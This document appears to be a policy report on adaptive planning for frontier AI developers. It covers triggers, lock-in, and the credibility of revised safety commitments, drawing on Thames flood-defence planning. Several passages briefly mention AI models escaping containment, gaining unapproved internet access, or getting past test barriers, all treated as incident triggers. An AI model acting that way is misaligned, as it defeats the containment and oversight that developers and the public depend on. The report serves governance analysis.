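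2. Assemble an initial plan and list the conditions it needs in order to succeed.
3. Look for threats and opportunities, and act immediately on those that cannot wait.
4. Choose signposts for the rest, with a trigger for each.
5. Prepare the response to each trigger, including any studies, designs or budgets it needs.

The response depends on how much has changed. Planners can take a defensive action, which protects the plan without altering it, or a corrective action, which adjusts it. If the original aims or assumptions no longer hold, they start again. They also prepare for good news, such as demand growing faster than expected.

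Marchau and colleagues illustrate the method with Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, using invented trigger values. KLM operated more than half of the airport's scheduled flights and might have moved many of them to Paris after merging with Air France. In the illustration, the airport recruits other airlines if KLM moves 25 percent of its flights. At 50 percent it converts the terminal for passengers who begin or end their journeys in Amsterdam, and at 80 percent it rethinks the whole plan. The airport also designs a new runway but doesn't start building it until a trigger is reached, such as more than 50 days of strong crosswinds a year for two years in a row.

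The airport's managers only have to agree on what they would do if KLM left, not on whether it will. Agreeing on a response is easier before anyone has lost a job or a contract.

The method has drawbacks. Monitoring can be complicated and expensive, some preparations turn out to be unnecessary, and politicians and company executives may resist committing themselves in advance.

### Adaptive pathways

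Haasnoot and colleagues introduced Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways in 2013 for plans that involve a long series of decisions. The method relies on the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action stops meeting its aim. Researchers developed this idea after new Dutch climate scenarios in 2006 forced the government to update plans based on the old ones. If engineers know that a dyke can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, a new climate forecast changes only their estimate of when the sea will reach that limit.

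Planners find the tipping point of each action and list the actions that could follow it. They draw the possible routes on a chart like a metro map, where each line is an action and each station is a point where planners can change to another. After comparing the routes, they choose a first action that leaves the good routes open. They monitor conditions and switch to another action before the current one reaches its tipping point.

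Marchau and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary river, the Waas, which is too shallow for large ships on 29 days in an average year. The planners want no more than about seven. They test four actions in 30 simulated climate futures:

| Action | Cost | When it stops meeting the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | €40 million | 2004 |
| Small ships | €40 million | After 2100 |
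| Small-scale dredging | Up to €20,000 a year | About 2082 in the harshest climate scenario, otherwise usually after 2100 |
| Large-scale dredging | Up to €220,000 a year | After 2100 |

The recommended first step is small-scale dredging, even though it might not last the century. It is cheap, and the planners can still switch to small ships or heavier dredging if the river gets much lower. Buying the small ships immediately would solve the problem permanently, but it would spend €40 million preparing for a change in climate that may never happen.

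### Flood defences on the Thames

British planners have applied the same approach to the Thames Estuary, where walls, embankments and movable barriers protect 1.42 million people from tidal floods, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The largest barrier, the Thames Barrier, closes when a dangerous tide is heading for London. Planning and building it and the related defences took 30 years after a flood in 1953. *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) puts the lead time for another major change at 20 to 30 years, so planners must start before the barrier is too low.

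Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to find the date for a decision. Planners monitor an indicator such as sea level, project when it will reach a threshold, and subtract the time they need to plan and build. They then move the decision earlier to allow for uncertainty in the projection:

$$t_{\text{decision}} = t_{\text{threshold}} - \text{lead time} - \text{safety margin}$$

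The table combines the thresholds in *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the deadlines in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An extreme tide here means a water level with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year. Heights are measured above Britain's standard reference level.

| Threshold | Work to finish before then | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
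| Extreme tide at Southend, near the sea, exceeds 5.24 m | Raise defences downstream of the barrier by 0.3 or 0.6 m | 2040 |
| Thames Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise defences upstream by about 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Extreme tide at the Thames Barrier exceeds 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m | 2070 |

The Environment Agency plans to choose among seven options for the barrier by 2040, 30 years before the chosen option is needed. Until then, it intends to secure land for all of them. If sea-level projections change, the agency will move the deadlines but keep the planned heights of the defences.

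According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency has brought forward the deadline for the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040. It now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work, after originally allowing five. A developer should also expect to underestimate how long its own preparations will take.

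The number of Thames Barrier closures is a noisy signpost. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures. The Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase. The threshold is an average, so one stormy winter did not trigger any building. The threshold is also partly a matter of judgement. In 2008, Ramsbottom and Reeder used a limit of 70 closures.

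The Thames plan shows that a public body can keep such a system running and revise it when the evidence changes. It provides less evidence about whether planners will switch routes on time, because the most expensive decision is still to come.

### When to start preparing

A developer can find its own decision date the same way, by subtracting the time it needs to prepare from the date a law takes effect. Suppose a federal law requires outside audits and takes effect six months after the president signs it, but the developer needs nine months to build an audit programme. If the president signs on 1 June 2027, the duty begins on 1 December. If the developer starts work on the day the president signs, it will be ready on 1 March 2028, three months late. To be ready in time, it would have to start by 1 March 2027, before anyone could be sure the bill would pass.

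Suppose that preparing costs 2 units and being unprepared costs 20, including the cost of building the programme late. If the chance of the law is $p$, preparing early is worthwhile when

$$20p > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 10\%$$

The break-even probability is the cost of preparing divided by the cost of being unprepared. The two advisers who put the chance of a strong law at 16 and 48 percent disagreed about whether to prepare when the break-even was 25 percent, but both would prepare if it were 10 percent.

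The company would not have to start in January. It can wait until 1 March and learn more without losing anything, provided it is confident that the president will not sign before June. If an earlier signature is possible, it should add a safety margin, as the Thames planners do.

The company can also divide the preparation into stages. In the stress test, a retainer with an auditing firm cut the preparation time to between two and four months, short enough to finish after signature. Suppose the retainer costs 0.5 units and the rest of the programme 1.5, which the company pays only if the law passes. The retainer is then worth buying when

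$$0.5 + 1.5p < 20p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 2.7\%$$

If the chance that the regulator will accept the firm is only 50 percent, the break-even rises to about 5 percent, which is still low enough for the sceptical adviser to agree. A small early payment therefore lets the company postpone most of the expense until it knows more.

xAI's 2026 challenge to a Minnesota law shows the risk of having no decision date. The law banned AI tools that make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and was due to take effect on 1 August. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The judge refused, noting that nearly three months had passed since the governor signed the law. In September the judge also refused a longer injunction, mainly because of the delay and because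 xAI had not shown irreparable harm.

An earlier lawsuit might still have failed. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge thought the balance of interests strongly favoured the state, and xAI has appealed. But xAI did not need a forecast to know about the law, because the governor had already signed it. A standing instruction to its lawyers to decide whether to sue within two weeks of any such signature would have removed one of the judge's main reasons for refusing to block the law.

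### What makes a good signpost

A signpost has to come early enough for the company to finish the prepared action. It should also be reliable, which Marchau and colleagues define as avoiding both missed signals and false alarms. These aims conflict because earlier evidence is usually weaker.

Haasnoot and colleagues found that monitoring the outcome planners care about most can work badly, because such measures often depend on rare extremes and reveal a trend too late. A developer that watched only for catastrophic incidents would have the same problem. Near misses, such as a model getting past one of several barriers during a test, happen more often and so give earlier evidence.

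People should be able to agree on whether a trigger has occurred. "The Senate passes the bill" is a good trigger, but the staff who have to respond would argue about whether "political support for regulation becomes strong" had happened. A trigger should also be hard for interested parties to manipulate. A developer may lobby against a bill, but it cannot conceal the result of the vote. A count of near misses is easy to manipulate if the team that wants to release the model decides what counts as one, so another team should keep the count.

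Draft bills are easy to observe but make poor triggers. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed auditing the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and in September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described another draft. A company that began a new programme for each draft would have started three in just over three months, and by early December none of the drafts had become law.

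Even a signed law can be a misleading signpost, because it may later be repealed. By July 2026, Colorado had already repealed its landmark law against discrimination by AI systems (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). That was not a frontier safety law, but a frontier safety law could also be repealed. Any preparation that is useful only under one statute can lose its value if that statute is repealed.

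Late warnings are usually more expensive than false alarms. Suppose one in five audit bills becomes law, and the developer has no retainer. It could start preparing when a committee approves a bill. This gives enough warning for 95 percent of the bills that become law, but committees also approve 40 percent of those that fail. Or it could wait until one chamber of Congress passes the bill. Only 10 percent of the failed bills get that far, but the warning is long enough for only 60 percent of the successful ones, because the president signs the others less than three months later. With the costs above, the average cost per bill is:

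| Start preparing when | Needed preparation | False alarms | Late warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president signs | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| One chamber passes the bill | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| A committee approves it | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Anyone introduces a bill | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 | 2.00 |

Committee approval is the best trigger here, although most of its alarms are false. A full-chamber vote is right more often, but relying on it loses as much as preparing for every bill. A late warning loses 18 units more than preparing would have, while a false alarm wastes only 2.

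Repeated false alarms also use up limited capacity, an effect the table leaves out. On the Thames, operators sometimes close the barrier because they are unsure how high a tide will be, and these closures count towards the limit of 50. If forecasts do not improve enough by 2040, the Environment Agency may have to raise the upstream defences sooner than planned. At a developer, false alarms take up limited staff time, and after several of them staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

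### A pathway from 2027 to 2029

Suppose the developer in the example adopts Core plus modules in January 2027. It puts its core safeguards in place and hires an auditor on retainer. It also keeps a single set of test records that staff can adapt for different regulators. Each of these actions has a tipping point and at least one possible successor:

| Action | Stops meeting its aim when | What can follow |
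|---|---|---|
| Auditor on retainer | A law requires audits, or the regulator will not license the firm | Full audit programme; a different auditor |
| Full audit programme | A law requires government approval before release | Government testing, using the same records |
| State modules | Federal law displaces the state duties | A federal module |
| Core safeguards | A model defeats them, or tests show that one could | Stronger safeguards; a pause in development or release |

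Four signposts show when to change the policy. Each has an owner with the authority and budget to carry out the prepared action, so nobody has to meet to decide who is responsible.

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor vote in Congress | Either chamber passes a bill that requires outside audits | Start the full audit programme | Head of safety |
| Court ruling on preemption | A federal appeals court blocks a state's frontier law | Stop adding to that state's module, but keep what exists until appeals end | General counsel |
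| EU investigation | The Commission opens formal proceedings against any frontier developer | Hold a practice inspection within 30 days and correct what it finds | Head of European compliance |
| Serious incident | Any developer's model escapes containment or causes major damage | Suspend similar tests within a day; recheck the core within 30 days | Head of security |

The floor vote was a poor trigger in the earlier comparison because it often came too late. The retainer solves that problem. Using the floor vote and the retainer together lowers the average cost to 0.92 units per bill, including the retainer. Waiting for the president's signature would cost 0.80, but only if the law gave six months' notice. The extra 0.12 protects the company if the final text gives less notice than that.

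The trigger for removing a module should be stricter than the trigger for adding one. A company that dismissed its state compliance team after a preemption ruling would have to rebuild it if a higher court reversed the ruling. Keeping the module for another six months costs much less.

A European Commission investigation into one developer shows others what the Commission is looking for, but it comes too late to warn the developer being investigated. This trigger could be met almost immediately, since the Commission was already preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in early December. The Commission can also impose interim measures without notice, so the plan has to include access for its evaluators from the start.

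From January 2027 the developer's plan depends on which laws pass. If the House passes an audit bill on 1 March and the president signs it on 1 June, the developer begins the full programme in March and is ready by July, five months before the duty applies. If a later Congress also requires government approval, the developer adds government testing in 2028, using the records it has kept since the beginning.

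In another scenario, Congress passes nothing. The developer renews the retainer every year and spends more on its state and European modules. If an appeals court blocks one of the state laws, the developer stops expanding the module for that law but leaves the others alone.

Either route could lead to a rollback in 2029, when a new Congress and a new president take office. The developer would then stop producing reports that no law requires but keep the core of its safety policy. It would have to decide separately whether to continue the audits, and the best evidence for that decision would be the problems they had found by then.

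A serious incident could occur on any route, and the response does not depend on the law. If a rival's model escaped its test environment, the developer would immediately need to know whether its own model could do the same. An incident might also speed up legislation, so the head of safety would have reason to start the audit programme without waiting for a vote.

The triggers cover only what the team has thought of, so the plan also needs regular reviews. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies combine predefined triggers with a review every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework, but the combination would suit a developer too. Planners on the Thames, where conditions change slowly, monitor every five years and update their plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

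### Lock-in

A pathway is useful only if the company can still change route. Marchau and colleagues use "lock-in" for situations in which earlier decisions leave few options for later ones. A developer's commitments vary a great deal in this respect:

| Commitment | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|
| Format of a report | A few days or weeks of work |
| Auditor on retainer | Ending a contract |
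| Filter on a released model | A software change and new tests |
| Specialist safety team | Months of hiring if the company dismisses it and then needs it again |
| Choice of training data | Another training run |
| Published, unconditional promise | A public retreat, and possibly legal trouble |
| Deleting test records | Impossible, although the company may be able to repeat some tests |
| Releasing model weights publicly | Impossible once others have copied them |

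Commitments near the top of the table need little analysis, because the company can try them and change its mind. The company should stress-test those near the bottom before making them, even if they cost nothing at the time. For example, deleting old records may save a little money this year but leave the company unable to answer a regulator in 2029. Keeping them preserves future options, as does securing land for every barrier option on the Thames, although privacy law may limit what the company can store.

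Switching also has a price of its own, which affects whether to begin with the cheaper action. Suppose a developer can rent a secure computing facility for 2 units or build one for 10. If a later law requires it to own the facility, it will have to build one anyway and pay another 3 to move. With a probability $q$ of such a law, renting first is cheaper when

$$2 + (10+3)q < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 62\%$$

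Without the cost of moving, renting would be the cheaper choice up to 80 percent, so planners who ignore the cost of switching will put off big investments too often. Haasnoot and colleagues found that including these costs can make some pathways much less attractive, and that the result depends heavily on when the switch happens.

Some lock-in is deliberate. A safety floor is valuable because the developer cannot easily abandon it when a rival cuts corners. The developer should stay flexible about how it meets a law and which tools it uses, but make it hard to lower the level of protection. It can still replace existing safeguards with stronger ones.

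### Decades of sea-level rise and months of AI progress

These methods come from fields where planners have plenty of time. Marchau and colleagues consider adaptive pathways particularly useful when planners can carry out actions quickly relative to the rate of change and can detect trends. Frontier AI often meets neither condition. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold. A nine-month programme that began with the announcement would have finished too late for that release.

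Laws can also change more abruptly than sea levels. Tide gauges at Southend show that the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 between 1990 and 2018. The acceleration was visible long before the defences had to change. No such trend preceded the American export order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026. Unlike the sea, legislators and rivals also react to what a developer does. A map of routes drawn in January could be out of date by March, and a company might still follow it because of the work that went into it.

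The best argument for these methods is that they do not depend on dates. The Thames planners kept the heights of their defences when they moved the deadlines. A developer can similarly tie a safeguard to what a model can do instead of the year it expects such a model, as most frontier safety policies already do. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model reaches the trigger sooner.

Legislation also gives more warning than its unpredictability suggests. Most bills go through committees and recorded votes before a president signs them, and many laws then allow time to comply. In the example, the floor vote on 1 March comes nine months before the duty begins, and a developer with a retainer needs at most four months. The Thames planners published their first plan in 2012, 58 years before the 2070 deadline for a job that takes up to 30 years. In both cases the warning is about twice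 as long as the work. Without the retainer, the developer would need all nine months.

A developer can also learn faster than a flood agency. It might reach several of its triggers in a single year and find out which ones came too late, while the Thames planners may not choose their barrier option until 2040. When events move quickly, there is also less time to argue about a response, so one agreed beforehand is more valuable.

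The usefulness of signposts and triggers depends on how much warning a threat gives and how long the response takes to prepare, both of which vary by threat. These methods suit statutes, phased duties and most court cases, where the developer can see a change coming and shorten its own preparation time. They help much less with emergency orders, stolen model weights and sudden jumps in capability. If the warning may be shorter than the time needed to respond, the company can't rely on a trigger and has to put the safeguard in place beforehand or accept the risk.

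## Keeping an adjustable commitment credible

A developer that plans its changes in advance still has to persuade others that each change belongs to the plan. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the old deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The published facts are consistent with that explanation, but an outsider could also suspect that the company moved the deadline because it had missed it.

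A policy that its developer can change will survive more regulatory futures than a rigid one, but others can rely on it less. Pathways and triggers make this problem more common. If regulators, customers and rivals treat every change as a retreat, the developer loses much of what it gained by publishing a policy.

### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent if it is sensible to make but later becomes too costly to keep. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that crosses a danger threshold, and the promise wins it customers and recruits worth $30 million. There is a 20 percent chance that a model will cross the threshold, and a delay would then cost $50 million. The expected cost is $10 million, so the promise is worth making.

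Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer faces a different calculation. It already has the $30 million. Breaking the promise would cost it, say, $15 million in lost trust, while keeping it would cost $50 million. If $L$ is the loss from breaking a promise and $C$ the cost of keeping it, a company that looks only at its own interest keeps the promise when

$$L \ge C$$

This developer would break it. Outsiders who can work that out beforehand will not believe the promise, and the $30 million will never arrive.

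A developer can therefore gain from a penalty on itself. If breaking the promise cost more than $50 million, outsiders could believe the promise, and the developer would expect a net gain of $20 million. But the same penalty would hold the developer to the promise even after a better safeguard had made the delay pointless. A good adjustable commitment lets the developer change the promise for that kind of reason, but not merely for convenience.

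Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Mengesha uses the term for "the costless announcement of commitments unlikely to be honored". Cheap talk may still be sincere, since some companies would delay a dangerous model without being bound to, but a company with no intention of doing so can publish the same commitment.

### How three policies have changed

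Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions. The table sorts the main ones by direction, which takes some judgement, and leaves out two versions with smaller changes:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; fewer fixed test methods | New threshold for AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
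| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Some former requirements become recommendations for the industry | Risk Reports, a public roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the full Risk Report | The company must disclose that it has redacted something |

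Over three years, Anthropic has loosened several promises about what it must do before training or releasing a model, and has mostly tightened its duties to explain itself. Outsiders can now see more of the company's reasoning but have fewer fixed rules to hold it to.

The May 2025 change shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first activated the safeguards that included it. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone planning a biological attack was more likely to get past a released model's protections than to use a stolen copy. That argument may well be right, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time would have wanted the same change.

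The log is also incomplete. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) compared five developers' policies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is highly critical of the leading developers. It found that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. No other developer in the comparison had made such a promise. The log's entries for 2024 and 2025 do not mention the removal, although it affects every other promise to stop, because a company with no reserves for a pause faces a higher $C$ when one is due.

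Anthropic was more open about its February 2026 rewrite. It explained that it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It also cited a RAND report that called the strongest security standard "currently not possible". By this account, the company had promised something it later found it could not deliver alone.

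thezvi is less forgiving, and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and was not at the company when it made them. Turnover of this kind makes promises less reliable even if nobody is insincere, because the people who must bear the cost may never have agreed with the promise.

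OpenAI has revised its policy less often. The *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises the December 2023 version as limiting deployment or development according to a model's risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the 2025 version, it may release a model at the High level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks (quoted by METR). The two rules give the same result if the safeguards reduce the risk to what OpenAI once called medium, but the newer rule depends more on the judgment of whoever assesses the safeguards.

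Google DeepMind's method of setting thresholds has changed little. In February 2025 the company based them on the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and METR's extract from version 3.0 has almost the same wording. Collman and colleagues object that such a list omits any path nobody foresaw. Their objection applies to both versions, so the text's stability counts for little in its favour.

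### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers' actions also show how they treat their commitments. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed the scaling of its models, partly by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach, early evidence about Astra's abilities and rapid progress in the company's internal research. OpenAI wanted its monitoring, alignment and security to catch up.

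Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Although Anthropic's pause at the end of November applied to release rather than training, few outsiders could have predicted it from the company's position in August.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. In the same period it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over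 safety concerns*).

These decisions are good evidence that a developer with a flexible policy will sometimes use its discretion to be careful, but weaker evidence that it will keep its promises. The companies chose when to stop and restart, and outsiders could not have checked either date against a published rule. OpenAI was also under pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's more cautious tone in September to warnings from former researchers, resignations and reports of security breaches. A company that pauses under that much scrutiny may behave differently under less.

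Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Altman would first have had to get those rivals to agree, but a coordinated pause would lower $C$ for each company because none would fall behind the others, so companies would keep more of their promises.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some developers make their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets it loosen requirements after a rival's release. Fortune emphasised that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, while The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* emphasised the condition that overall risk must not increase. Both descriptions are fair, and how far the clause protects the public depends on how strictly OpenAI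 applies that condition.

Anthropic's current clauses instead add duties, including a duty to delay, when rivals behave well. This gives a careful rival a reason to publish its evidence, because doing so could oblige Anthropic to delay. But the duty to delay requires strong evidence about all competitors at that level, so one careless or secretive company can keep it from applying.

The best defence of such clauses is that people know in advance when a promise will lapse. If a company would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure, a conditional one is more honest and lets others plan for the change. It can also avoid a pointless sacrifice when a rival's unprotected model has made a safeguard much less useful.

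Critics can answer that these clauses let the least careful company set the standard. They also give a developer an incentive to find fault with its rivals, because a low opinion of their safeguards justifies weakening its own. Even honest mistakes could be enough. Suppose two developers both have safeguards worth 10 points on some scale, adopt a clause like OpenAI's, and loosen as far as it allows. Each must stay $m$ points above its rival but underestimates the rival's safeguards by $e$ points. At each revision, a developer's new level is

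$$s_{\text{new}} = \min(10,\; s_{\text{rival}} - e + m)$$

If the required margin is 1 point and the error is 2, the first developer drops from 10 to 9 and the second to 8. After six revisions, one of them is down to 4, although neither meant to fall below the other. If the error is only half a point, neither developer loosens its safeguards. If one developer cuts its safeguards to 6 for some other reason, the clause lets the other fall to 6.5 but then requires the first to return to 7, and both climb back to 10.

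The example ignores OpenAI's condition about overall risk, which would stop the decline if OpenAI judged that risk correctly. It also assumes that both companies have the clause, and a rival without one could stay at 6. Still, it shows that the clause is safe only if developers' errors about one another are smaller than the margin they must keep. Developers know so little about one another's safeguards that errors as large as the margin are quite plausible.

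As with the safety floor, the kind of safeguard matters. A clause that ties a commitment to what rivals do makes sense for misuse filters, but not for containment or weight security, which prevent harm whatever competitors do.

Mengesha considers a similar Anthropic provision. He approves of it because it is conditional and transparent, but points out that it only relaxes commitments and does not help companies respond once something has gone wrong.

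### What the law adds

A law can make a promise more credible by raising $L$, the loss from breaking it. In the earlier example, trust is worth $15 million and the delay costs $50 million, so a fine has to add at least $35 million to $L$. If a regulator has an even chance of proving the breach, the fine must be at least $70 million. The FRONTIER Act would cap fines for most violations at $1 million a day. If breaking a safety promise counted as such a violation, the developer would have to face the maximum fine for 70 days before keeping the promise became cheaper.

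Under California's SB 53, a developer can be penalized for violating its published framework, but it may change the framework, even to weaken it. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

The Federal Trade Commission has broader power because it can act against deceptive practices in most industries. In general, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency has long used this power against companies that break their privacy promises. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry does not establish that either company misled anyone.

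This power applies imperfectly to safety policies. A promise to contain dangerous models mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, so the developer could argue that the promise did not influence the people who bought its product. That argument would be weaker if the developer had used its safety record to sell the product. A developer is also in a better position if it publishes a revision before acting on it than if it quietly departs from its published policy.

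Investors also have legal protection, because companies can be liable to them for misleading statements in a prospectus. This liability, which a safety policy on a website does not create by itself, gives company lawyers a strong reason to disclose a danger early. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in an earlier amendment to its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research, before declaring in the November amendment that it had done so.

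All these penalties depend on someone enforcing them. In the rollback future, the fines disappear along with the rules that bound the company's rivals, so $L$ falls as $C$ rises. A promise that relies entirely on the law for its credibility will be weakest in that future. A developer that wants its safety floor to survive a rollback needs a penalty for breaking it that doesn't depend on regulation.

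### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

Legal force may also discourage companies from making specific promises. In November 2026 WilmerHale advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments", and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A cautious company could follow this advice by replacing "we will test every model for 30 days" with "we aim to test our models thoroughly", which nobody could enforce.

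Some evidence fits this worry. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal duties in a separate document. A company that does this can put its most ambitious promises in a document the statute does not cover, although a court might not accept the distinction.

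The timing suggests that SB 53 does not explain all of the move towards less specific wording. Anthropic had already replaced fixed test methods with general requirements in October 2024, almost a year before California's governor signed the law. It gave scientific reasons then, and in 2026 it also cited competition and an unfavourable political climate. Some of the wording in Anthropic's policy has also become more exact since SB 53 took effect. The research threshold now specifies costs within a factor of five of human researchers, and compares progress with the fastest extended period over at least three generations of models.

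Compliance documents can be more precise than voluntary ones. OpenAI's legal framework quantifies severe risk using figures from the statute, while Anthropic's voluntary policy gives no figures for it. Lawmakers can also require precision in other ways. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached.

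Enforcement probably encourages companies to write vaguer policies where they can choose their own level of detail, and much less so where the law prescribes one. Documents from three developers are too few to settle this. A fair test would compare many policies before and after they became enforceable, and would include policies from companies the law doesn't cover.

### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

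The simplest remedy is to let a developer strengthen its policy immediately but require a slower process to weaken it. Anthropic uses the same procedure for both, and its board only has to consult the Trust. The company could keep that procedure for stricter rules and require the Trust's consent for looser ones.

Somebody then has to decide which changes loosen the commitment and which tighten it. Anthropic presented six months between evaluations as a way to get better tests, and it might have been right. A workable rule is to treat any change that removes or narrows a duty as a loosening, unless an independent reviewer disagrees. If loosening is harder than tightening, though, a company may hesitate to add a safeguard that it cannot easily drop. It can address this by adding new safeguards for a trial period with a published end date.

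### Notice periods

Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without warning. A notice period of, say, 90 days before loosening a rule would give employees, regulators and customers time to object. It would also help outsiders notice when a rule is being loosened just before it would apply. If Anthropic had announced its narrower security standard 90 days ahead, critics could have asked whether it would soon have had to meet the old one.

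A fixed waiting period can be too slow for AI. Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, and a sensible rule change might be just as urgent. A better design is to hold each model to the rules in force when its training began, unless the new ones are stricter. The developer could then loosen its policy for future models, but not for the one it is eager to release. This addresses time inconsistency because the developer has to decide before it knows which rule will be inconvenient. The design would need an exception for rules that turn out to be harmful, with an outside body approving each use.

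### Published reasons

A company can usually find a respectable reason for changing a commitment. Its reasons are more useful when it also publishes the old text. Anthropic's policy page lists marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions, but none for the major rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, where readers most need them. A complete comparison would have saved readers from having to search for the missing promise about finances.

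Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a better model because it preserves each former goal with its original wording and target date. In February 2026, for instance, the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It said it was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. It reported success in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, but readers can compare the result with the original goal.

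The company has also adopted a "comply or explain" rule for its Risk Reports. It will either keep its practices in line with what a report describes or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Because the reports come out every three to six months, the company may explain a change well after making it, which is too late for a safeguard in the floor.

### Outside review

An independent reviewer can help outsiders to separate adaptation from retreat. Suppose half of all developers are sincere and loosen a rule in 20 percent of years, when the evidence justifies it. The other half are opportunistic and do so in 60 percent of years. An outsider who sees a developer loosen a rule should lower the chance that it is sincere from 50 to 25 percent:

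$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 25\%$$

Now suppose a reviewer endorses 90 percent of the sincere changes and 30 percent of the opportunistic ones. An endorsed change leaves the chance that the developer is sincere at 50 percent, because sincere and opportunistic developers each get an endorsement in 18 percent of years. A change that the reviewer refuses to endorse lowers that chance to below 5 percent. Even a fallible reviewer therefore lets a sincere developer adapt without losing trust, provided the developer cannot choose a reviewer who endorses everything.

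Anthropic's rules partly guard against that. They bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company and teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on such work. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, and METR used a similar freedom in its November review of the risks from Anthropic's July models. The company also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures.

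But the reviewers assess Risk Reports, and the policy gives them no role in approving changes to it. A full review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, starting within a week of the board receiving the report, so the company may have acted before they respond. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

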